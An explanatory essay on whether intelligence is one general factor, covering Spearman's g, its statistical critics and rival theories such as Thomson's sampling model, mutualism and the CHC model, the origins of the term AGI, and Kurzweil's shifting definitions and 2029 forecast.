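# General intelligence or narrow excellence: whether intelligence is one factor, and how the answer shapes definitions of AGI

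## What "general intelligence" and "narrow excellence" mean

Loosely defined, general intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of mental task. Narrow excellence is performance at or above human level on one or a few tasks, without comparable ability on others. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether general intelligence in people is a single thing. Since the early 2000s, AI researchers have had a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. They disagree about which people it must match, on which tasks, and on how many.

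The usual example of narrow excellence is a chess program, which excels at chess but cannot translate a sentence or add up a restaurant bill. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, and today's chess programs beat every human player. A classic chess program works by search. It considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on, then picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest reply.

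A person who played chess as well as Deep Blue would strike most of us as very intelligent. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explained why the same conclusion fails for the machine. "No one is born knowing chess", so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that would also serve for many other things. Deep Blue's engineers did the learning on the program's behalf. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess demands of people (planning, evaluation, several kinds of memory and learning), and many researchers assumed that a machine would need all of them to win. Chollet pointed out that someone with those abilities can learn chess, but there is no clear path from chess back to the abilities.

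### Three meanings of "general"

The chess program falls short in three ways. It does only one thing well (breadth), its skill at chess doesn't suggest skill at anything else, as a person's might (correlation), and it cannot learn a new game (adaptability). People who argue about general intelligence often switch between these criteria without noticing.

Breadth means doing many tasks well. It is a property of a single system, and it depends on how many tasks are included and how hard they are. A savant is brilliant at a few things. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) asked whether the opposite could also exist, an assistant that is not especially clever but can do a wide range of tasks, provided they are all simple.

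Correlation is different because it describes a group of systems, not any single one. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. Near +1, people who do well on one test also do well on the other. At 0, one score doesn't help predict the other, and below 0, people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests taken by people. So people well above average on one test are, on average, about half as far above average on another, with many exceptions. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single "general factor", *g*, to explain it, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts. But *g* describes a population, and Hernández-Orallo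 and colleagues stress that it does not measure how general any one member of that population is.

Adaptability means learning new tasks quickly. Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the popular definitions partly by this difference.

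The invented scores below show how a system can fit one meaning without fitting another. They run from 0 to 100, and a typical adult gets 50. The card game is new to all three systems, and each gets ten practice hands before the test.

| System | Chess | Translation | Arithmetic | New card game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant | 70 | 80 | 75 | 10 |
| Learner | 20 | 30 | 25 | 90 |

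The assistant is general in the sense of breadth, since it beats the typical adult on three of the four tasks. It is not adaptable, because it barely improved over ten hands of an unfamiliar game. The learner is worse than a typical adult at every task it has encountered before, but with a month of practice it might well overtake the assistant at chess.

Of the six possible pairs of the four tasks, only translation and arithmetic correlate positively. Chess and translation correlate at about −0.23. So although this group includes a broad system and an adaptable one, skill at one task doesn't tend to go with skill at the rest, though three systems are far too few for real statistics. Scores can also correlate strongly when every system is weak. If three systems scored 5, 10 and 15 respectively on every task, every correlation would be +1, but none of the three could do anything well. Anyone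 who finds strong correlations among AI models' scores therefore still has to show separately that the models are any good, or that they can learn.

### Scores and abilities

Most of the evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with known right answers, on which researchers score models. Benchmarks are popular because every model gets the same questions and running the test again costs little.

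A score, though, only records how the test-taker did on those questions. When we infer an ability from it, we conclude that they would also do well on other questions of the same kind. A child who gets 18 out of 20 on a multiplication quiz may know how to multiply, or may have memorised most of the answers. The score is the same in both cases, but only a child who can multiply will do about as well on a quiz with new questions.

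Chollet described two ways developers can get a high score from a program that lacks the ability the score would indicate in a person. One is to build the answer into the program. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the developer solves the puzzles in such a case. The other way is to supply a huge amount of practice. OpenAI trained its program Five on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2, and Five beat top human players. Within days of its public release, however, players well below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it. Five could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

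Today's models have a far wider range than those older systems, but their scores can still overstate their abilities. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine that does well on a bar exam or college entrance test may still be unable to do what a person with the same score could do. We trust these exams for people because we know roughly how people come to pass them.

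Benchmarks are still useful for measuring specific skills. If the only goal is a machine that plays chess, its chess results are the right measure, as Chollet says. But those results alone don't show generality. A claim of breadth needs tests of many different abilities, and a claim of adaptability needs tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before. Correlations between scores can also mislead, because developers who prepare a model for every well-known test at once could raise all its scores together, even if no single underlying ability improved.

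### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. In it, Gubrud warned that new technologies could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or have any ability their work did not require. Generality here mostly means breadth, measured by whether the systems can replace people.

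Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and the term was later invented a second time. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious AI projects. Goertzel's working title was "Real AI", but he found it too provocative because, as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" in reply to an email asking friends for ideas.

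The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using a rival term, "strong AI", for much the same thing. Goertzel's 2011 blog post *Who coined the term "AGI"?* gives two reasons for avoiding it. Its opposite, "weak AI", is a needlessly insulting name for a system like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel and a colleague organised a first AGI workshop in 2006, and annual conferences followed from 2008.

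The name "AGI" was meant to set research on general intelligence apart from other AI research, and not everyone liked the distinction. Scientific American quotes Mitchell describing it as an attempt to recover the field's original goal after years of work on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that cast everyone else's research as trivial, although some of the game-playing work later helped advance the whole field.

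The term "AGI" has combined all three meanings of "general" almost from the start. The definition in Goertzel's book, reprinted in Kahn (2026), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, covers both breadth and adaptability, since it requires the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones. It also requires a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding but doesn't specify how much. Goertzel saw it as a strength of the name that it recalls the *g* factor, which is a matter of correlation. This mix of meanings probably helps explain why people still disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

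### The objection that no intelligence is general

Some researchers think the idea of general intelligence is a mistake. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, adding that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Gopnik argues that different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children, for example, have constantly changing minds, which makes them fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners.

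This idea is based on the explore–exploit trade-off from computer science. Time spent trying things out to learn how the world works can't be spent using what one already knows to reach a goal. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) argues that the long human childhood evolved to allow wide exploration before the demands of goal-directed life begin, and presents evidence that children sometimes explore more than adults do. A lecture summary from the Santa Fe Institute adds a third stage, old age, which Gopnik associates with caregiving and passing on culture.

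There are two claims here, and they need different evidence. The weaker one is that no single kind of intelligence can do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue for it forcefully, again using chess as the example. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human player ever, yet ordinary software plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. On this view, people think their own intelligence is general because they cannot see which abilities they lack.

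Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem supports their case less than it seems to, because it counts all conceivable problems equally, and Chollet notes that the problems that come up in our universe are far from evenly distributed.

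Still, the weaker claim is very probably true. Goertzel conceded, while defending the term, that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. This is only a minor problem for AGI as long as AGI means matching people on the things people do. Goldfeder and colleagues think that a goal defined this way does not deserve the word "general", and that it leaves out useful tasks that people can't do. Those objections are reasonable, but they do not show that the goal is out of reach.

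Gopnik also makes the stronger claim that getting better at one kind of thinking means getting somewhat worse at another. If that holds widely, a single system that is excellent at everything people do would be hard to build, or would turn out to be several separate systems combined. The positive correlations between human test scores do not rule this out. Competing abilities ought to produce some negative correlations, but the scores mostly compare one person with another, while Gopnik's trade-off is between stages of the same life. The correlations also do not prove that a single ability underlies the scores. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Results in sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would probably all correlate, although fitness depends on many separate things, and even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes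 a related criticism of AI researchers who look for *g* in machines, on the grounds that the statistics behind *g* cannot identify a single cause.

Following the same learner over time, with its resources fixed, would give better evidence. If training a model of a given size to explore more widely consistently made it a worse planner, and other pairs of abilities showed the same pattern, that would support Gopnik's claim. Improvement at both abilities would count against the claim if the model stayed the same size, but would be much weaker evidence if the model were larger, because extra capacity could reduce the competition between abilities without eliminating it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer some indirect evidence against Gopnik. Across several tests of people, other animals and AI systems, they rarely found that more capable groups were less general. However, their tests measured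 skills that the test-takers already had, while Gopnik's argument is mainly about how minds learn.

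## What tests of people show about a general factor

The evidence for a general factor began in 1904, when Spearman reported in *General Intelligence* on pupils at a village school in Berkshire and at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. The preparatory school gave him exam rankings for 33 boys in classics, French, English and mathematics, which he adjusted for age. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, he also had a music ranking and the results of his own test of the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear.

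All 15 correlations between these six measures were positive, averaging about 0.61. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French. The lowest was 0.40, between music and pitch, so a boy's rank in music correlated more strongly with his rank in classics (0.63) than with his sense of pitch.

Spearman came to treat each score as the sum of two parts, a general factor shared by all tests and a specific factor unique to each test. A test's correlation with the general factor is called its loading. If the theory is right, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 at 0.45. School subjects should also rank in the same order by their correlations with any other measure. In Spearman's data, classics came first, then French, English and mathematics, whether he compared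 them with each other, with pitch or (apart from one tie) with music.

The samples were small, though, and some results depended on large corrections. Among 36 village children, the correlation between intelligence and pitch discrimination was −0.25, and it became positive (0.41) only after Spearman corrected for measurement error and age. In another group of 24, his correction for error raised the correlation between intelligence and the senses from 0.38 to 1.01, above the maximum possible value of 1. He concluded that intelligence and the senses shared a single common factor. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) recounts how larger and more varied sets of tests later refuted the two-part theory, because some correlations remained after researchers allowed for the general factor.

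The positive correlations between cognitive tests have held up much better. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations were positive. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) covers 97 samples totaling 52,340 people. A single factor emerged directly in 71 of the samples, and 23 of the other 26 produced several factors that reduced to a single factor when analyzed further.

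### How to calculate a general factor

Researchers usually describe the size of a general factor by its variance share. This is the fraction of the differences between people's scores, across all the tests, that a single number per person accounts for.

One common method is principal component analysis. The first step is to rescale every test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which gives K tests a total variance of K. The next is to find the weighted sum of the scores that differs most between people, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. If every pair of tests correlates at the same value, r, then all the tests get equal weight and the sum has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r. Dividing by the total gives:

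share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first component has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 out of a total of 4, or 62.5%. The table gives the share for other cases.

| Correlation between tests | 4 tests | 10 tests | 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 47.5% | 37% | 31.8% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 55% | 51.3% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 82% | 80.5% |

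The first principal component of four uncorrelated tests still accounts for a quarter of the variance, because there are only four tests. A small set of tests therefore makes the general factor look bigger. If the first component accounts for 60% of the variance in four tests, those tests are more weakly correlated than forty tests whose first component accounts for 55%.

Factor analysis, the other common method, counts only the variance that the tests have in common. If all the correlations equal r, the general factor accounts for a proportion r of the total variance, however many tests there are. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a study of volunteers in a large British health project, the correlations among four tests ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. The first component accounted for 55% of the variance, and the general factor accounted for 40%.

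The choice of method probably explains some of the disagreement about how much of the variance *g* accounts for. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give the usual range as 40–60%. The average in the 31-country study was 45.9%. *g, a Statistical Myth* gives a lower typical figure of around a third.

These percentages are not evidence of a single underlying ability, because whenever every correlation in a table is positive, one factor must correlate positively with every test. *g, a Statistical Myth* describes a simulation that generated 1,000 tables of random positive correlations for five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, about as much as in real data, although no ability had produced the numbers. The essay also analyses the features of different cars. The leading factor rises with price,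 weight, engine size and almost everything else except fuel economy, so it amounts to the car's size. This factor is a useful summary, but it does not cause a car to have a large engine. The empirical finding about people is that their scores on different tests correlate positively, and *g* is a way to summarise it.

### Whether different tests give the same *g*

Two sets of tests could each produce a different general factor. The psychologist John Horn argued that the general factor, *g*, would be arbitrary if it changed with the choice of tests.

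In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues tested whether different sets of tests yield the same general factor, *g*. They studied 436 adults aged 18 to 79, most of them twins who had grown up apart, or the twins' relatives or spouses. Participants took 42 tests from three batteries, which are sets of tests meant to be used together. Different psychologists had designed the batteries, with different ideas about intelligence. One emphasised verbal knowledge and finding rules, another emphasised patterns and shapes, and the third was a standard IQ test in which people mostly answered in their own words. No task appeared in more than one battery. The researchers calculated *g* separately for each battery, and the correlations between the three were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the result with five batteries.

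These near-perfect figures are for factors that a statistical model estimates after allowing for measurement error. Ordinary total scores would agree less closely. Even so, the figures largely answer Horn's objection, at least for broad batteries. The objection still applies to narrow batteries, since a "general" factor from five vocabulary tests would mostly measure vocabulary.

According to Conway and colleagues, people's *g* scores also predict outcomes including school achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes *g* as one of the best predictors of performance at school and work. It also reports that the parts of an IQ test with the highest loadings on *g* tend to predict school grades and class rank best. But, as the title suggests, abilities other than *g* add some predictive power.

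So *g* reflects more than the peculiarities of particular tests. But prediction does not require a single cause. If school subjects and mental tests use the same hundred separate skills, a summary of the test scores will predict school grades well.

### One cause or many

The simplest explanation for *g* is that it is a real property of the mind or brain that varies between people and affects everything they do on a test. Spearman thought of it as "mental energy". Others have suggested the speed of mental processing, the capacity of working memory (which holds information in mind while we use it) or some general quality of brain tissue. In *General Intelligence Factor* (1984), Jensen defended *g* as the largest single source of differences in complex mental work, but acknowledged that there was no generally accepted theory of what it is. A later review, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence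 differences*, still calls the cause of the correlations a mystery.

#### Thomson's sampling theory

Godfrey Thomson's *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) showed that Spearman's pattern could appear without any general cause. Thomson and his students threw dice to simulate 36 boys taking ten tests. For each boy they threw 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none towards more than five. The scores still passed Spearman's statistical check for a general factor.

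In a simpler version, the mind contains 1,000 small abilities that are uncorrelated with one another. Each test measures the sum of 500 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 250 abilities, half of what each one measures, so their expected correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. With four such tests, the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance, as in the earlier calculation, even though no general ability caused the correlations.

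Tests can also use fractions of the pool other than half. If one test uses a fraction p₁ and another a fraction p₂, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂) (Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*). This equals √p₁ × √p₂, the same product of loadings that Spearman's theory predicts, so a test that draws on more of the pool appears to have a higher loading on *g*. *Measuring mental capacity* fits both models to test scores and describes the models as "statistically indistinguishable".

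Sampling also explains why different batteries agree. If two batteries have ten tests each, and every test draws on its own random half of the pool, the total scores on the two batteries will correlate at about 0.91. The correlation approaches 1 as the batteries get longer. Thomson would therefore have expected the findings of Johnson and colleagues, although they are often taken as support for a single ability.

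Tredoux replies that Thomson assumed general ability without admitting it. If every one of the small abilities can help with any test, then together they are just general intelligence divided into parts. He also complains that Thomson never explained how a mind would find the right abilities for a problem and combine their partial answers. The second complaint is a good one, and the first has some force because a person with more of these abilities would do better at nearly everything. The two theories still differ in practice, because improving a single *g* should raise every score, while improving one of Thomson's small abilities would help only on tests that use it.

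In 1916 Thomson called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went, and he did not claim to have disproved it. But Tredoux shows that he later came to believe in his own theory.

#### Mutualism

Abilities may instead start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues called this mutualism and showed mathematically that it is enough to make all the correlations positive.

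Suppose that two abilities would each reach some level on their own, and that these levels are unrelated across people. Each ability also gains a fraction m, here a quarter, of whatever level the other reaches. Someone with a high natural level in the first ability will then end up higher in both, and the final levels will correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), or about 0.47. In this example, the general factor in adults' scores was not there at the start, so it cannot have caused their abilities to develop.

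In *More Than “Just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) object that mutualism treats mental processes as equals, whereas test scores have a layered structure, with some abilities closer to *g* than others. This is a problem for the simplest version of mutualism, in which every ability helps every other equally. If some abilities helped each other more than others, clusters of closely related abilities could form, but researchers would have to show that these match the clusters found in test scores.

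#### Process overlap

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016, partly to repair Thomson's idea. Thomson left his small abilities undefined and assumed that each test draws on a random sample of them. Kovacs and Conway instead distinguish specific mental processes, such as those for handling words or shapes, from those of executive attention, which keep a goal in mind and shut out distractions. Many different tests involve executive processes, so these contribute most to the correlations between scores, but no single process is necessary for every question.

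The theory also holds that a person must meet each kind of mental demand in a task separately. Strength in one spatial skill can make up for weakness in another, but not for weak attention. Suppose a puzzle needs both spatial skill and attention, and someone has a 95% chance of meeting the spatial demands but only a 50% chance of meeting the attention demands. Their chance of solving it is 0.95 × 0.50, or 47.5%. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%, whereas perfect attention would raise it to 95%. Executive attention therefore limits performance on many tasks without being an all-purpose intelligence.

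This theory is the easiest of the many-cause explanations to test, because it specifies which processes ought to matter. It fits the strong link between working memory and reasoning on unfamiliar problems. It also explains why verbal tests correlate especially well with other verbal tests, which Thomson's original theory did not. But Conway and colleagues concede that the theory, as first proposed, treated the executive system as a "black box". When they reanalysed three existing data sets, the results did not match the pattern in their own simulation. They mostly blame the earlier studies' methods. They may be right, but the theory still lacks direct confirmation.

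More correlations between tests will not settle which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict positive correlations. Tests that each measured only one process might help. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, sampling theory predicts that the correlations would vanish with such tests, but they seem impossible to make. It would be more practical to improve one ability and see which others improve. So far, there is good evidence that human test scores have a general factor, but no decisive evidence that a single general ability produces it.

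### Thurstone, Gardner and the CHC model

Some psychologists have objected more to the use of a single number than to the explanation of *g*. The most influential early critic was Louis Thurstone, who in the 1930s analysed test scores in a way that produced several factors and no general one. Jensen lists the best established of these "primary mental abilities" as reasoning, verbal comprehension, verbal fluency, number, spatial visualisation, perceptual speed and associative memory.

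Spearman's general factor, *g*, was still implicit in Thurstone's results. Factor analysis lets researchers divide the same correlations in different ways, and Thurstone's division left out *g* and spread what the tests had in common over the primary abilities. Tests of those abilities still correlated with each other. Thurstone eventually pointed out that if the factors are also allowed to correlate, analysing them a second time gives a general factor above them.

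That reply upheld *g*, but the primary abilities still matter. Johnson and colleagues, who firmly believe in *g*, estimate that it accounts for perhaps half of the differences in mental ability. They warn against treating the rest as noise, since numerical skill, memory span, processing speed and several other abilities also appeared consistently across test batteries. Two people with equal *g* can differ greatly in what they are good at, as Thurstone's approach would suggest.

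Howard Gardner went further in 1983, with a theory of multiple intelligences that included musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence as well as the usual verbal and logical kinds. He drew on cases in which brain damage destroys one ability and spares another, and on prodigies and savants with one extraordinary gift. Such cases are good evidence that the mind has separable parts, but they do not show that abilities are uncorrelated in the general population. Under Thomson's theory or mutualism, separate abilities can still correlate.

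Gardner's supporters can answer that ordinary mental tests rely heavily on language and logic, and so favour *g* from the start. This is a fair criticism of many test batteries, and there is much less evidence about interpersonal skill than about vocabulary. But Spearman's music ranking tested neither language nor logic, and it still correlated with every school subject at 0.51 or more. He did note an exception that fits Gardner's view, since the school's best musician did not stand high in his studies. With only 22 boys, both the correlations and the exception are weak evidence. Whether to call an ability an intelligence is partly a choice of words, but researchers can measure whether it correlates with other abilities.

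The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model combines much of this work. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which we use to reason about new problems, from crystallised ability, the knowledge and skills we have acquired. John Horn added more broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers. Narrow skills are at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed are in the middle, and *g* is at the top. Some researchers now use the model's broad abilities to score AI.

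Horn and Carroll, two of the three researchers the model is named after, disagreed about its top layer. Horn rejected it because he regarded general scores as mixtures of distinct abilities, with no more unity than any other average. Carroll accepted *g* but conceded that its lower-level ingredients "colour" it in each set of data. The best argument against Horn is that broad batteries agree with each other, but Thomson's model shows that an average of many separate abilities would be just as stable.

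It is also unclear which broad ability is closest to *g*. Sarraf and colleagues report that fluid reasoning is often almost identical to *g* when researchers compare broad abilities, but that tests of acquired knowledge tend to have the highest loadings when they compare individual tests. In the data from Johnson and colleagues, the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, a well-known set of abstract puzzles, had a loading of only 0.67. Cattell explained this pattern by arguing that people invest their fluid ability in learning, so their knowledge reflects their past reasoning. Sarraf and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak and propose two general factors instead of one.

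Conway and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They call the CHC model an excellent description of how abilities correlate, but say people mistake it for a theory of how the mind works. The model shows that memory tests form a cluster, but doesn't explain what someone does when remembering a phone number. It is most useful as a checklist for people who want to test a broad range of human abilities and see which ones they have missed.

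### What *g* does not measure

Because *g* describes a population, a person can be given a *g* score only by comparison with others who took the same tests. The score would change if the comparison group changed, even if the person stayed the same.

People with a high *g* score can still be below average on some tests. For example, *g* might account for half of the variance in each of ten tests, with the other half unique to each test. If scores follow a bell curve, people one standard deviation above average in *g*, who are ahead of about 84% of the population, have about a 16% chance of scoring below average on any given test. About 82% of them will score below average on at least one of the ten.

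The variance share also leaves out anything that everybody can do. If all the adults in a study understand simple spoken sentences perfectly, their scores on that task do not vary, so the task contributes nothing to *g*. But a machine that was supposed to match people across a wide range of mental tasks would have a serious gap if it could not understand such sentences.

The most important limit for AGI is that correlations do not depend on the overall level of performance, as the earlier example of three uniformly weak systems showed. A general factor could account for 60% of the differences between AI models whether those models failed at nearly everything or outperformed every human.

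## Where Kurzweil and Bostrom draw the line

Correlations can't show when AI has caught up with people, so anyone who wants to mark that point has to choose the tasks, the people and the standard. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who preferred the term "strong AI", describes the point where AI matches people and has long predicted that AI will reach it by 2029. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is best known for describing a later point, superintelligence, where AI is far ahead of people.

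### The bet on the Turing test

In a 1991 interview quoted in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*, Kurzweil said that AI systems could emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain". In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a valid pass would mean that AI had mastered language and common sense as people have.

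Turing left most details of his test open, including how long the conversations should last. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) gives the rules. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member chooses three judges and three people to compete with the machine. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may lie about their lives. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least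 two of the three people.

Even a machine that imitated a person perfectly could fail the test. If each judge guessed at random which of the four candidates was the machine, it would fool at least two judges about 84% of the time. If the judges also ranked the candidates at random, the machine would be more likely than not to rank high enough, but far from certain to do so. A single failed trial would therefore be weak evidence that a machine fell short of people.

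Kurzweil points out that a machine could also fail by being too good. If it instantly solved any maths problem, the judges would know it wasn't human, so it would have to hide many of its abilities. He expects any AI that can pass to be far better than the best humans in most fields. The test doesn't require this, because the committee doesn't have to choose experts as the human competitors. The test does measure breadth, since the judges can ask about anything, and they could test adaptability by teaching the candidates a new game.

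When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil rejected the result and posted a transcript to show its failings. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed. The bet's stricter rules are meant to avoid such claims. In August 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' public forecasting question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) was an 85% chance that an AI will pass under those rules.

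### From "the full range" to an expert in every field

In a 2005 essay for Forbes, Kurzweil defined narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" (quoted in Treder, *Advanced Human Intelligence*, 2005). His examples included programs that diagnosed heart disease and landed airplanes. Strong AI would have "the full range of human intelligence" (The Kurzweil Library, *Long Live AI*, 2005).

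It is not clear whether he meant one person's range, which includes conversation, everyday planning and perhaps a profession, or the range of the whole species, which also includes Einstein's physics and Shakespeare's sonnets.

Kurzweil was more specific in June 2024. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described AGI as the point where a computer can do anything a human can. About a week later he emailed Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, who had taken one of his interviews to mean that he had postponed AGI to perhaps 2032. In the email, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil denied having revised or redefined his prediction. He still defined AGI as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" and expected it by 2029. He called matching the best human poets "a higher bar" that might take longer.

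In a 2025 podcast interview, Kurzweil set a different standard for AGI: "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time." The quotation comes from TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, an AI-written, human-edited summary of the episode. In 2026 he described AGI in similar terms and still predicted it for 2029.

An AI that understood contracts as well as a bright graduate, but not as well as a commercial lawyer, could count as AGI under the definition in the email but not under the one in the podcast. No human would meet the podcast standard, because nobody is an expert in every field.

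Kurzweil could reply that he has only described the same machine in different ways. An AI that has to match an educated person at everything will probably surpass that person in most fields before it catches up in its weakest one. He makes much the same argument about the Turing test in his 2024 book. The prediction is plausible, but a definition has to specify when the term starts to apply, and the two standards could give dates years apart.

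In a podcast interview in June 2026, Kurzweil said that because definitions differ, there would be about three years of claims that AGI had arrived before people generally agreed. This is realistic, but it makes his forecast harder to test. If some people announce AGI in 2027 and others still deny it in 2030, he and his critics can both say they were right. His bet with Kapor is a better test because it has fixed rules and a deadline.

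### What the 2029 date rests on

Kurzweil told Science Friday that he based most of his predictions on a single chart, which shows how much computing power a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation. According to his 2024 book, that amount doubles about every 16 months. To get a date for human-level AI from the chart, he also needs to estimate how much computing power matches a human brain.

That estimate has changed. In 2005 it was 10 quadrillion calculations per second, which Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy by around 2020. In 2024 he said he had estimated about a trillion, to be reached in 2029. Taken literally, the later figure is 10,000 times smaller. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, since that is how the chart measures computing power. In that case $1,000 would buy a quadrillion, still a tenth of the 2005 figure.

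If computing power doubles every 16 months, a tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's capacity moves the date by about four and a half years, and a 10,000-fold change moves it by almost 18. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gives one estimate of about 100 trillion operations per second, based on the part of the eye that detects edges, and another of about 100 quadrillion, based on the number of neurons and the connections between them. This thousandfold gap corresponds to about 13 years of progress.

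Hardware has also improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected in 2005, when he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10 quadrillion calculations per second in 2020. The latest figure he gave Science Friday was 135 billion per dollar, or 135 trillion for $1,000, which is about one seventy-fourth of his prediction. If that figure is for 2023, the last year on the chart in his book, $1,000 will not buy 10 quadrillion until about 2031. He may have counted calculations differently the second time, but that alone would not easily explain such a large difference.

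In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argued that brain scans were improving exponentially and working models of the brain would follow, so the software would be ready by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so it is unclear why the software would be ready in time. In his 2024 book, he mostly credits recent breakthroughs to better algorithms and large amounts of data, rather than the brain research he emphasised in 2005.

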